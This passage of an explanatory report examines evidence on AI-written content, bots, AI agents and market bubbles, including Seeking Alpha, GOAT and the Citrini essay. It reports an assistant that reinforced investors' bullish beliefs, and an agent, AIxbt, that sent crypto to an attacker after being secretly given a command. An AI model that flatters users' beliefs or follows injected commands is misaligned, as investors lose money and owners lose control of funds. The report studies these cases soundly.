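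In an earlier draft, Peng and colleagues found that AI articles did not predict future returns on either site, so this result depends on the method. *The AI Content Problem*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises a second study, by Mark Bradshaw, Chenyang Ma, Benjamin Yost and Yuan Zou, of about 76,000 Seeking Alpha articles. In the ten minutes after publication, trading volume rose by 15.6 per cent for human articles and 8.0 per cent for AI ones. AI articles also received fewer comments, and editors were less likely to pick them out for readers.

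The two results may be compatible. If investors respond weakly to an AI article at first, the price would adjust to any information in it over the next week, when Hirshleifer and colleagues found the extra return.

Bradshaw and colleagues also found that authors who adopted AI published 33 per cent more articles than those who did not. The proportion of companies with coverage rose from about 40 to 47 per cent at the peak of AI use, and many of the additional companies were small ones that analysts had neglected. Their prices reflected news faster and their shares became easier to trade. Since attention-sensitive assets are often hard to value, more analysis of this kind could make some of them less prone to bubbles.

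The difference between the sites could come from their readers, their authors' pay or the companies they cover, as well as from Seeking Alpha's editors, whom Hirshleifer and colleagues partly credit. Human articles on Seeking Alpha also preceded a similar drop in extreme rises, of 31 per cent, so AI had little to do with the drop there.

### Bots before language models

Automated accounts were posting about shares long before they could write fluent analysis. *Financial bots and retail trade*, a thesis from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, attributes 70 per cent of stock-related tweets to unverified automated accounts. Most of these accounts have strong ties to outside websites, so many may just be advertising those sites' content. They post hundreds of times as much as people do but interact less with other users. They also concentrate on shares with high recent returns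 so, as on WallStreetBets, the returns may be attracting the posts rather than resulting from them.

*Social media bots and stock markets* (Fan, Talavera and Tran, 2018) used about 49 million tweets from 2015 to 2017 that named companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Bot tweets appeared to affect volatility and trading volume, but not daily returns. They slightly lowered intraday returns, but the effect vanished within 30 minutes.

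The 2019 version by Fan and colleagues covers 55 of the companies and does report a significant relation between bot tweets and daily returns. The result changed between versions, which is a reason for caution. Both versions are also limited as evidence about bubbles because they study the largest British companies, whose shares are among the hardest for a crowd of small buyers to move.

In another case, programs were involved in both the posting and the trading. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) describes how automatic trading algorithms picked up an orchestrated online discussion of one company and traded heavily in its shares. Investors had lost money by the time analysts recognised the orchestration and trading stopped. *Cashtag piggybacking* (2018), a study of spam and bots in stock tweets, mentions what seems to be the same case. The case suggests that fake discussion could lead to automated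 buying without language models. However, the role of the posts is hard to confirm because outsiders can see the posts and the price but not why a private trading program bought.

It is even less clear how much bots contributed to GameStop's rise. Semenova and Winkler's sample ends before the episode, so their results don't cover it. *To the Moon* (2023), which studied tweets around collective trading by small investors, left open whether bots could manufacture such an event or whether its effects come entirely from real investors. It also recommended filtering out bot messages, which its own method did not do. Even an accurate count of GameStop bots would be weak evidence of their influence, because hundreds of thousands of people are known to have traded the shares.

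### The fake accounts that praised DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 per cent. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, linked the fall to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a capable AI model. According to one source, about 3,000 fake accounts had inflated the DeepSeek story beforehand.

In *DeepSeek hype fueled by fake profiles*, Cyabra, which sells tools for detecting fake accounts, examined 41,864 profiles that discussed DeepSeek between 21 January and 4 February and classified 3,388 of them as fake. The fake profiles were most active on 3 February, when they published 2,158 posts. Nvidia's shares had fallen a week earlier, on 27 January, so those posts can't have contributed to the fall. Cyabra does not report how many fake posts appeared before 27 January, and it presents no test of their effect on share prices.

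Cyabra's evidence that the accounts formed one coordinated network is also weak. It cites reused profile pictures, simultaneous posting and recent creation dates, but ordinary spam accounts share these features, and some of the accounts were using the DeepSeek hashtag to sell crypto tokens. Many accounts posted identical comments, which suggests scripted bots rather than a language model writing varied posts.

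A separate claim fits the timing of the fall better. *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout* (Paul and Nellis, 2025) reported findings by Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, that accounts including those of Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media had promoted the launch in the days before the fall. Many were official accounts amplifying real news coverage. The story of 3,000 fake accounts moving Nvidia's shares probably combines Cyabra's number with Graphika's dates.

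The selling also had an obvious explanation that didn't involve fake accounts. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* (2025) attributes it to concerns about increased competition. Investors may have overreacted, but DeepSeek's model was a real product that people could test. The episode is therefore poor evidence that fake accounts can move a very large company's share price, and it is no evidence about bubbles because it was a sudden fall.

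Cyabra has since published broader figures in *The Fake Networks Manipulating Stock Market Conversations*, which classified 13 per cent of the accounts discussing ten shares on X as fake in 2024 and 17 per cent in 2025. The company says its method is more than 90 per cent accurate, but if it wrongly flagged even 8 per cent of real accounts, these could make up half of the accounts classified as fake. Some details are also inconsistent. Cyabra describes an account created in May 2025 that posted about 18 times a day and had published over 17,400 posts, which would take more than two and a half years at that rate.

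Cyabra also describes a network that promoted Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company. In 2025, 1,188 fake accounts produced 35 per cent of the conversation about the company but received only about 400,000 views, or roughly one view per account per day. A network can therefore produce much of the discussion about a share without reaching many people.

### Whether AI text persuades investors

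Language models can be persuasive when people do not discount a message because of its source. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite two experiments from 2025. Schoenegger and colleagues found that language models outperformed human persuaders who had an incentive to succeed, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that it took little prompting to turn a model into a tool for political persuasion. These results make it plausible that an AI account posing as a person could persuade readers. But a reader who buys a share on an account's advice is risking money, and so has more to lose than someone who changes an answer in an experiment.

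Financial readers who can recognise AI text appear to discount it. Peng and colleagues cite research on a large peer-to-peer lending site, where lenders relied less on borrowers' self-descriptions once these had a recognisable ChatGPT style. They also cite a study in which investors reacted badly to signs of AI writing in company reports. The weaker trading response to AI articles on Seeking Alpha fits this pattern.

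An operator who wants to persuade investors therefore has a reason to hide the AI, for example by instructing it to write in forum slang, but style alone may not persuade them. Bradshaw and colleagues found that AI-assisted articles by authors with at least 18 months on Seeking Alpha produced much stronger market reactions than those by people who had joined just after ChatGPT's launch. The experienced authors may have written better articles, but the result also suggests that readers trust a track record, which a newly created AI account lacks.

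### Assistants that rarely disagree

Investors who doubt a story might check it by asking an AI assistant. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 retail investors and found that nearly half already used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret financial information. If assistants tend to confirm what investors tell them, they could strengthen belief in a story even if no AI account had promoted it.

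In *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2025) had a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, reply to real WallStreetBets posts and compared its replies with those people had written. To score each reply, they asked a language model how likely the share was to rise, first showing it only the post and then adding the reply.

The average AI reply raised that probability by 3 percentage points, while the average human reply lowered it by 23. Most of the 26-point gap came from human scepticism, since the AI made the conversation only slightly more bullish than the post already was. An investor who consults an assistant instead of the forum may mainly miss the objections that other people would have raised.

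The assistant's replies were more bullish than human ones even when the post was bearish, so it was not just agreeing with everyone. Telling it to respond as a professional investor narrowed the gap with human replies by only 14 per cent. A version of the same model that had not been trained to be a helpful assistant was less bullish, so that training probably accounts for part of the effect. Human evaluators who prefer supportive answers may teach a model to give them.

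The main weakness is that the same model wrote the AI replies and scored them. The researchers repeated the scoring with the untrained version and counted a shift only when both scorers agreed on its direction. The result holds up, as AI replies made the conversation more bullish for 39 per cent of all posts, compared with 17 per cent for human replies. But the study tested only one small model from 2023, and no investor read the replies. Larger assistants may hedge more, and investors may ignore what assistants tell them.

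If newer assistants share this lean, it would matter most for shares that are already popular. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.7 million share-related questions that users asked a large Chinese AI service in the first half of 2024. The number of questions about a company depended mainly on its size, recent share performance and media coverage. Investors may therefore be most likely to consult an assistant just after a price has moved and the story explaining the move has begun to spread.

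## Crypto tokens promoted by AI accounts

Researchers who study shares have had to infer the effect of AI-written posts from averages over many posts and companies, but crypto offers one well-documented individual case. In October 2024 Truth Terminal, an AI account on X, endorsed Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a new meme coin. Within six weeks the coin's market value (its price multiplied by the number of tokens) reached about $1.3 billion. It is unclear how much of that value was due to the AI account.

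### How GOAT rose and fell

Truth Terminal belongs to Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand. In March 2024 he had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus model talk to each other with no fixed task. Some of their conversations produced a mock religion based on an obscene internet image from 1999. According to the crypto news site Unchained, Ayrey used Claude Opus again to draft a paper about the religion. He then trained a different model on this material and connected it to X.

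*Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, dates the account's first posts to 17 June and its first mention of the image to 8 July. From then on, the account said its purpose was to spread the joke. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen noticed the account that same week and asked what it would do with money. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, it asked for its own processor, money for further training and a financial reserve, and mentioned a plan to launch a crypto token. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin and called it an unconditional research grant. The journalist Burt Helm reports that the account had only a few dozen followers before Andreessen followed it. It later had about 250,000, according to the media company Pirate Wires.

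At 10.11 p.m. on 10 October, the account posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus that would fulfil an old prophecy. Just over an hour later, an X user posted a link to a token with that name. An unknown person had created it on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can quickly issue a token on the Solana blockchain. At 1.16 a.m. Ayrey asked the account whether it endorsed the token, and twelve minutes later it replied that it did.

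| Date | Market value of GOAT | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024 | $19,500 at the day's lowest price | An unknown person creates the token |
| 11 October | | Truth Terminal endorses it |
| 16 October | $346 million at its highest, then about $268 million | |
| 24 October | $722 million | The crypto exchange Binance opens futures trading in GOAT |
| 17 November | About $1.36 billion | Highest price |
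| 19 December | $510 million | |
| April 2026 | $18.9 million | |
| August 2026 | $14.1 million | |

The figures for the first day, the peak and April 2026 come from CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus*. The August figure, 99 per cent below the peak, comes from CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*. The other two values, one from between the first week and the peak and one from after the peak, come from McGrath (2024), *Solana soars 19% thanks to an AI memecoin frenzy*, and McGrath (2024), *Ew*.

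The account's posts helped create the token, whereas the rumour in Merton's example only affected a bank that already existed. One post named something imaginary, and a reader made a tradable version of it the same evening. The account had also been talking about a token since July, so its followers had reason to expect one.

### How much the AI did

Some descriptions of Truth Terminal make it sound like an autonomous agent. Horowitz and Andreessen's *Truth Terminal* (2024) calls it an autonomous chatbot that generates its content independently. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) says Ayrey built it to post without human intervention.

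Ayrey gives a different description in CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. He says he selects among branches of the model's output, finds the parts that stand out and steers it towards novelty. A language model can continue the same text in many ways, so whoever chooses between the continuations strongly influences what an account appears to think. ChainCatcher's article on the Andreessen gift, *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000*, likewise reports that the model wrote all the posts and the developer reviewed them before releasing a selection.

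Ayrey's version of events deserves the most weight because he ran the system and had little to gain from making it sound less independent. It does not establish that he approved every post in October, and the interviewer introduces the model as having "limited autonomy". But the account made the endorsement in reply to Ayrey's question about one particular token. Nobody has shown that the model would have found and promoted GOAT unprompted.

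Sources also disagree about which model the account ran on. Know Your Meme names Claude 3, probably because Claude Opus wrote the conversations used for training. The LessWrong reconstruction names Llama 3.1, but Meta released that open model in late July 2024, about five weeks after the account began posting. ChainCatcher names the earlier Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which fits both the dates and the "Llama 70b" in CIP's introduction.

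People carried out most of the steps that turned the account's posts into a market. Andreessen supplied money and an audience, a stranger issued the token, and traders and reporters spread the news. The account's wallet received more than 1.9 million GOAT on 12 October and had sold none when the token's whole supply was valued at $268 million. Its holding was then worth about $526,000.

The AI still mattered. Ayrey told CIP that its humour had persuaded him to take actions on its behalf, and a human comedian posting the same jokes would probably not have received $50,000 from Andreessen. In October some followers argued that spelling mistakes showed a person was writing the posts. Ayrey replied that a model with little polishing also makes mistakes. The price depended less on who was right than on how many buyers thought other buyers would believe the promoter was an AI.

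When Andreessen publicly denied creating GOAT or owning any, a well-known meme-coin trader called Ansem took the denial as good news. He replied that he was amazed Andreessen had no tokens and suggested that crypto traders could push the price very high. Ansem was predicting what other traders would do, as in Keynes's newspaper competition, and he could do that without any opinion about the AI.

### Why small purchases move the price so far

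A share's price has some connection to profits, which gives sceptical investors a reason to buy when it falls far enough, but a meme coin's price has no such connection. The way meme coins trade also makes their prices unusually sensitive to the first people who notice the tokens.

Pump.fun sells a new token at a price set by a formula called a bonding curve. Each purchase raises the price, and the price climbs more steeply as more tokens are sold (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading*). Buyers also pay a 1 per cent fee.

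Here is a simplified version. Suppose a billion tokens are for sale, and the formula keeps this product constant:

($10,000 + money paid in) × tokens left

The first token costs $0.00001. Three people then spend $10,000 each. Later they sell everything back in the order in which they bought. Ignoring fees:

| Buyer | Tokens received | Price after the purchase | Money received on selling |
|---|---|---|---|
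| First | 500 million | $0.00004 | $26,667 |
| Second | 167 million | $0.00009 | $2,424 |
| Third | 83 million | $0.00016 | $909 |

The price rises sixteenfold on $30,000 of purchases, without any news about the token. The first buyer makes $16,667, and the other two together lose the same amount. If the third buyer had sold first, the gains and losses would have been divided differently, but they would still have added up to zero. A steep price rise is therefore no evidence that a promotional post was right, because any purchase on a bonding curve raises the price.

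GOAT soon traded in liquidity pools, which are stocks of two assets that a program will exchange for each other. According to Unchained, its two main pools held about $5.6 million in total when the token's market value was $268 million. The simplest kind of pool holds equal values of both assets and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If GOAT's two pools were a single pool of this kind, it would hold $2.8 million in GOAT and $2.8 million in SOL, Solana's own currency. Someone who spent $280,000 in SOL on GOAT would increase the SOL side by 10 per cent, so the GOAT side would shrink to 1 ÷ 1.1 of its former size. GOAT's price in SOL is the amount of SOL divided by the amount of GOAT, so it would be multiplied by 1.1 × 1.1, a rise of 21 per cent.

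That purchase adds $56 million to GOAT's market value, or about $200 for every dollar spent. Bouchaud estimated that each dollar spent on a company's shares has a lasting effect of about $1 on its market value. The gap is very large, though this comparison overstates it somewhat, because the $200 is an immediate effect that may shrink if other holders sell as the price rises.

Sales move the price as sharply as purchases do. If the account had sold its $526,000 of GOAT into this pool, it would have received about $443,000 and cut the price by 29 per cent. The 50 largest holders owned roughly 30.5 per cent of the supply, worth $82 million at the quoted price. If they had all sold to the pool at once, they would have received $2.7 million in total.

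The market value of $268 million is the latest price multiplied by a billion tokens, most of which nobody was selling. It therefore does not mean that buyers had put in that much, or that holders could have taken it out. Early holders could cash out only as new buyers arrived. Many did arrive, and about $120 million of GOAT changed hands in one day that week, more than twenty times what the two pools contained.

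### What the endorsement can explain

GOAT first rose soon after the endorsement, and no other news explains why this token took off from among the many on Pump.fun. The account very probably helped start the rise, but this evidence doesn't show that its posts sustained a market value of $1.3 billion.

The LessWrong reconstruction cites a second example as evidence that the account could move markets. On 21 October Truth Terminal briefly endorsed a token called Russell, which rose 30 per cent within hours. But moves of that size were common. The Block reported on 25 October that GOAT had fallen by nearly 17 per cent in a day and Fartcoin, another token linked to the account, by more than 30 per cent, while some smaller AI meme coins had lost over half their value. One rise of 30 per cent in such a market could have been chance. A convincing test would compare every token the account endorsed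 with tokens of the same age and size that it ignored.

After Donald Trump won the US presidential election on 5 November, traders expected friendlier crypto regulation. McGrath reports that meme coins added $41 billion in value after the election and reached as much as $137 billion. GOAT peaked twelve days after the vote, so the last part of its rise may owe more to the election than to anything an AI posted.

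The general boom does not explain GOAT's fall so well. By 19 December GOAT had fallen about 60 per cent from its peak. A sharp sell-off in meme coins that week accounts for some of the loss, but Fartcoin nearly doubled in the same week. McGrath attributes the fall to GOAT having become old news. Edward Wilson, a meme-coin trader who also worked for the data firm Nansen, had told Unchained in October that such coins are fundamentally about attention, and that nobody could tell how long GOAT would keep it.

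GOAT also shows how noise trader risk, which De Long and colleagues described, may keep sceptics from correcting such a price. Binance's futures contract let traders bet on a fall with positions of up to 75 times their deposit. Someone who bet against GOAT at about $0.72 on 24 October was eventually right, since the price was about $0.014 in August 2026. But at the November peak, they would have been losing 88 per cent of the bet's original size. A trader using the maximum leverage would have lost the whole deposit after a rise of only 1.3 per cent.

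### Organised pumps and faked crowds

A promoter can pump a token on these markets without an AI celebrity. Luo and colleagues describe how manipulators exploit copy trading, a service that automatically repeats the trades of a wallet with a good record. The manipulator funds new wallets that seem unconnected, creates a token and has a program buy it through all of them. Followers see what looks like independent demand and buy. The manipulator then sells from every wallet, and the followers bear the loss.

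The first purchases can occur in the block of transactions where the token first appears. Solana adds a block about every 0.4 seconds. Programs called sniper bots watch for new tokens and buy within the first five blocks, or about two seconds. No one can read a post and buy that fast, so people who respond to a promotion buy later on the price curve than these early buyers.

Two more kinds of bot simulate interest in a token. Bump bots repeatedly buy and sell the same quantity of it, because each trade on Pump.fun pushes the token's name onto the front page. Comment bots fill the token's discussion page with praise. Luo and colleagues identify comment bots partly by their slogans, which are unrelated to the surrounding conversation. This clue would be much less useful if the bots used a language model, which could easily write comments that respond to other people.

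To see whether followers could protect themselves, Luo and colleagues built a system of language models that judges tokens, wallets and timing, and tested it on records from 6,000 meme coins. The wallets it selected earned an average of 14 per cent per investment, but people copying those wallets would have earned an estimated 3 per cent because of costs and late entry. Ordinary readers who follow an AI account's endorsement don't have this system and can't trade as quickly.

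The record on GOAT is too incomplete to show whether it fits this pattern. The token existed for over two hours before the account endorsed it, so insiders or lucky strangers had plenty of time to buy. Unchained compared its ownership with that of World Liberty Financial's token, where ten addresses held more than 97 per cent. GOAT's looked fairly dispersed, with 30.5 per cent in the top 50 wallets. But a count of wallets is weak evidence because one person can control dozens, and the blockchain's public record of sales does not identify the sellers.

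### The tokens that followed

AI had helped to sell a meme coin before Truth Terminal. In May 2023, *This artist just made a memecoin that skyrocketed to a $77 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023) described Turbo, a token that the digital artist Rhett Mankind created mostly by following GPT-4's advice. AI invented the coin rather than promoting it, but the novelty was enough to give it a market value of $77 million.

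GOAT's success led to many more AI meme coins. Two weeks after GOAT's launch, these coins had a combined market value of more than $2 billion, up 24 per cent in a day, and GOAT made up over a third of the total. One newcomer, a token promoted by a chatbot called Luna, rose 8 per cent on a day when most of the others fell.

Fartcoin was the most successful of these tokens. An AI chatbot suggested the idea and an unidentified person launched it on Pump.fun, much as with GOAT. Its market value passed $1 billion on 19 December, two months after its launch. Truth Terminal's wallet held some Fartcoin, and a rise in the token's price in October appears to have made the wallet worth more than $1 million. Wylie Aronow, a Fartcoin holder who co-founded the crypto company Yuga Labs, said it succeeded because it was the easiest AI token for an outsider to understand.

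Fartcoin counts against the idea that only the first AI-promoted token could succeed. But it launched in the same month as GOAT, was linked to the same account, and had a joke that people could enjoy without being interested in AI. It is therefore better evidence that one fashion can support several tokens than that an unknown AI account could start a new fashion.

Later agents controlled real money, and some lost it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes AIxbt, a popular agent that sent about $100,000 in crypto to an attacker who had secretly given it a command. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. These losses came from security failures and errors, not from falling prices, but they add a risk for anyone who buys a token because an agent backs it.

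Marino and Juels also mention ElizaOS, a free toolkit for building crypto agents. It offers a "Token Launcher" that issues meme coins, manages their liquidity and creates viral campaigns. An operator could use it to have one agent issue, promote and trade a token, tasks that several people handled for GOAT. The tool's description is evidence that this is technically possible, but not that anyone would buy the token.

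### Tokens on a network for AI agents

On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents could both talk and create tokens. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts by about 175,000 agents from the site's first 61 days. Token commands made up 62.8 per cent of the posts.

Most of these commands claimed newly issued tokens. An agent posted a line of code naming a token and an amount, and an outside website credited the tokens to the agent. The agent's operator could later link a crypto wallet and move the tokens onto a blockchain. Agents could claim at least 29 different tokens this way, with names such as CLAW and GPT. The posts had a median length of 78 characters, and 8.2 per cent received a comment, compared with 61.3 per cent of posts in ordinary language.

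Accounts claimed tokens by posting a command, which is not the same as paying for them, and Ayan's data include no prices, so this activity is not evidence of a speculative mania among machines. The system spread as operators configured their agents to take part. Ayan could not tell which accounts were agents acting on their own, which were agents following a person's directions, and which were people, because Moltbook did not check.

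Only 3.7 per cent of posting agents posted both token commands and conversation. Almost 64 per cent posted only token commands, and about 33 per cent posted only conversation. If agents had been talking one another into buying tokens, many of them should have done both. Even among the agents that did both, 58 per cent issued a token command before their first ordinary post, so the talk usually did not come first. Cryptocurrency and finance accounted for about 11 per cent of the conversation, well behind AI tools and coordination between agents.

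The rush was also short. On 9 February, two weeks after Moltbook opened, agents published more than 356,000 token posts, 96 per cent of everything posted that day. By March, daily token posts had dropped to about the level of ordinary posts. Moltbook is good evidence that agents can produce huge amounts of token activity, but it offers almost no evidence that their stories attracted buyers or raised a price.

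### A bubble, a pump or a fashion

GOAT was a bubble by definition because it was a meme coin with a lasting price. Its market value was above $500 million for most of the two months after 24 October, which is too long for a price shock, and nobody was waiting for a correction that would show its true value.

The token's rise also shows signs of having fed itself. The token had about 20,000 holders in its first week, and trading depended on a steady supply of new ones. Articles about the account came to focus on the rising price, and they brought the account more readers. Nobody has measured how many buyers came because of the posts, the coverage or the price chart, so the strength of each part of this loop is unknown. CoinMarketCap counted 75,900 holders in April 2026, but that figure doesn't settle the question because many of them may have kept tokens that were no longer worth selling.

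The evidence for a pump, which needs a dishonest seller, is much weaker. Andreessen denied holding any GOAT, Ayrey said he would not trade on inside knowledge, and the account's wallet had not sold in the first week. The unknown creator or the earliest buyers could still have sold dishonestly. It is also unclear what the false claim would have been. The account's posts were obvious nonsense about a mythical species, although a buyer who thought no person was selecting the posts could fairly say they were misled. A pump could have happened even if securities law does not cover meme coins, though the law's coverage affects who could face charges.

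A bubble can also be a fashion, since a fashion concerns what people are buying. On this reading, buyers were persuaded by a story that people told about an AI, in which a strange machine had invented a religion, obtained money from a billionaire and acquired its own coin. This fits the way tokens with an AI connection rose together in October, including ones unconnected to Truth Terminal. It also fits GOAT's loss of more than half its value while Fartcoin was reaching its high, as if traders had moved to a newer version of the joke.

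In the epidemic model, a story about the first AI to promote a coin should have a high reproduction number. By the hundredth such account, the story is no longer news, so each person who hears it will probably tell fewer others. An operator could try to compensate by running more accounts, but more than 100,000 agents issued token commands on Moltbook, and most of those posts received no comments.

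This would not protect buyers from an AI account that conceals what it is, because the account's appeal would not depend on the novelty of AI. It would have to give people some other reason to care about its token, and would compete with thousands of human promoters trying to do the same. GOAT is weak evidence of how such an account would do, since everyone who bought GOAT on Truth Terminal's recommendation could see that Truth Terminal was a bot.

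## False reports and viral scenarios that moved markets

Most false reports that have moved share prices made a claim that people could check, such as that a bomb had gone off or that tariffs were about to change, and prices usually returned to normal once somebody checked it. Truth Terminal's posts about a mythical goat made no such claim. In February 2026, shares fell after a small research firm published an openly fictional account of 2028, which nobody could disprove that week.

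The table compares that essay with four false reports. The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large US companies.

| Item | Who made it | Was AI used? | How it spread | Size of the move | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House explosions, April 2013 | Syrian Electronic Army | No | Hijacked news agency account | S&P 500 down about 1% | Minutes |
| Explosion near the Pentagon, May 2023 | Unknown | Probably, for the image | Twitter accounts with paid badges | S&P 500 down about 0.3% | Minutes |
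| Risk warning about iFlytek, May 2023 | Unknown | Yes, according to the company | Chinese social media | Shares down about 9% at worst | Partly the same day |
| Tariff pause, April 2025 | Unclear | No sign of it | X, then CNBC and Reuters | S&P 500 from a steep loss to a gain | Under an hour |
| Citrini essay, February 2026 | Citrini Research, with Alap Shah | Not known | Substack and X | Named companies down 4 to 9% | Most of the index's loss by the next day, software shares within weeks |

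### Reports that someone could refute

On 23 April 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported Syria's government, took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency. They posted that two explosions had hit the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. The S&P 500 lost $136 billion within three minutes, according to Wang and Saxena. Reporters at the White House could see that nothing had happened, AP announced that its account had been hacked, and the index recovered within minutes. Like GOAT's market value, the $136 billion is calculated by counting every share in existence, although hardly any of those shares changed hands in that time.

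In May 2023, Twitter accounts falsely reported an explosion near the Pentagon, sharing an image of black smoke beside a building. Oddities in the image suggested that it was AI-generated. One of the accounts, called Bloomberg Feed, had a paid badge but no connection to the news agency Bloomberg. The S&P 500 dipped slightly and recovered, and the local fire department said there had been no explosion.

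The false report from the hijacked account was made without AI, yet it moved the index about three times as far as the AI image did. The comparison is rough because an injured president is worse news than smoke near a government building. But it fits a finding by Wang and Saxena about AI traders. Some false reports changed the traders' decisions every time, but never did so once the researchers removed a named source or a "breaking" label, even with the claim unchanged. AI makes it easy to produce a convincing picture or paragraph, but it doesn't supply a news agency's reputation.

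Two days after the Pentagon image, shares in iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, fell by about 9 per cent at one point after a warning about serious risks at the company spread online. This was a much larger move than the one that followed the image. iFlytek said that a generative AI tool had written the warning. This is the closest of the five cases to an AI-written rumour moving a share price, although iFlytek had a strong incentive to discredit the text.

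Market Realist's *AI-generated fake news has the power to trigger a stock market crash* (2026) retells CNN's reconstruction of how a misread answer led to the false tariff report of 7 April 2025. Fox News asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the US National Economic Council, whether President Trump would consider a 90-day pause in new tariffs. Hassett answered that the president would decide what he would decide. At 10.11 a.m. a post on X misreported this as news that a pause was coming. CNBC put the claim in a banner, and Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500, which had been down as much as 4.7 per cent that morning, was briefly up 3.4 per cent, then fell back when the White House denied the report. Prices had started to recover before the first post, so the false report does not account for the whole swing.

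Traders who saw the claim on X, CNBC and Reuters might have thought three sources supported it, but CNBC was repeating X and Reuters was repeating CNBC. A network of AI accounts could deliberately create the same impression, but this rumour became credible because the two news organisations reported it.

On 9 April Trump did announce a 90-day tariff pause for most countries, though not for China. The S&P 500 rose 9.5 per cent that day, so anyone who had bought at the peak of Monday's false rally and held on was in profit by Wednesday evening. On Monday the White House could refute the claim that it was considering a pause, but not a guess that one would come.

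### The Citrini essay

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* consisted entirely of guesses of that kind. Citrini, a small investment research firm founded by James van Geelen, published the 7,000-word essay on Substack on Sunday 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028. By then AI agents have replaced large numbers of office workers, unemployment has passed 10 per cent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 per cent. Companies produce more than ever, but the people they have laid off stop spending and start to miss their mortgage payments.

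The scenario also described how particular companies would suffer. AI agents that shop for their owners look for the cheapest way to pay, so they avoid Visa and Mastercard fees. Programmers use AI to build cheap copies of the delivery app DoorDash. Software companies lose customers and default on loans from private lenders. The preface called this "a scenario, not a prediction".

The link on X had tens of millions of views by the time the stock market opened on Monday, according to Gouws's *Technology is rain* (2026). Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, reposted it with the comment "And you think I'm bearish", according to Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026).

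It isn't known whether AI helped to write the essay, because the preface neither mentions nor rules out help from a language model. According to the preface, Alap Shah, a friend of the firm, posed the question, he and Citrini brainstormed the answer, and Citrini wrote the text. The episode is therefore evidence of how a popular story can affect prices, but only indirect evidence about AI-written stories. An essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer, published earlier that month, is more plausibly AI-written. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning* quotes one critic who called it "AI-generated word salad", and others who replied that its huge audience proved Shumer's point about AI. But nobody has tied that essay to a particular fall in prices.

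### Which shares fell, and what else happened

Monday 23 February was a crowded day for news. These are the main falls, with the explanations that reporters gave at the time:

| Shares | Fall | News that reporters linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| KKR (private equity) | 8.9% | The essay, which names the company |
| American Express | 7.2% | The essay, which names the company |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | The essay, which names the company |
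| Uber, Visa, Mastercard, Capital One, Apollo | 4% or more | The essay, which names all five |
| IBM | 13.1% | An Anthropic announcement about old software |
| CrowdStrike (computer security) | 9.8% | An Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| AppLovin (advertising software) | 9.1% | An SEC investigation, or fear of AI competitors |
| Monday.com (office software) | Over 7% | A downgrade by the investment bank Jefferies |
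| S&P 500 | 1.0% | Higher US tariffs and fear of AI competitors |

The exact figures for the first three come from a CNN report quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *More takes on Citrini* (2026). *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, by Vlastelica and Ford, lists the other companies the essay names.

Hybrid Horizons lists IBM's fall, the company's worst in a day since 2000, among the essay's effects. An announcement by Anthropic on Monday is the more likely cause. Anthropic said its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. The tool already existed, and the work it targeted was an existing source of income for IBM.

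AppLovin's fall shows how loosely reporters assign causes. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, attributed it to fear that AI competitors would take the company's customers. Barchart's *Stocks Finish Sharply Lower on Trade Uncertainty and AI Disruption Fears* linked it to the SEC's statement that an investigation involving the company was still active. Both explanations rest on little more than timing. Choe's report, which AP distributed that evening, doesn't mention Citrini and gives most space to Trump's decision on Saturday to raise a new tariff from 10 to 15 per cent.

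The evidence that the essay moved prices is better for the companies in the first four rows. Their shares fell between four and nine times as far as the index, and card networks and delivery apps have little in common apart from being named in the essay. No report gave another reason for their losses, so the essay very probably caused a good part of them. A firmer test would compare each company with a similar one that the essay didn't mention, such as a rival lender or delivery service.

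The essay followed falling prices as well as preceding them. Lichtenberg reports that software shares had lost about $2 trillion in the preceding weeks because investors feared that Claude's new abilities would make the products unnecessary. StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026) is a transcript of his interview with the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots. In it, van Geelen describes the essay as a response to these market movements and says his firm is always looking for a narrative that connects them. Falling prices led him to write a story, and some prices fell further after he published it, which is Shiller's loop running downwards. The Jefferies downgrades may be part of this loop too, since the bank cited "negative sentiment" about AI as a reason for them.

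### Why an essay without new facts could move prices

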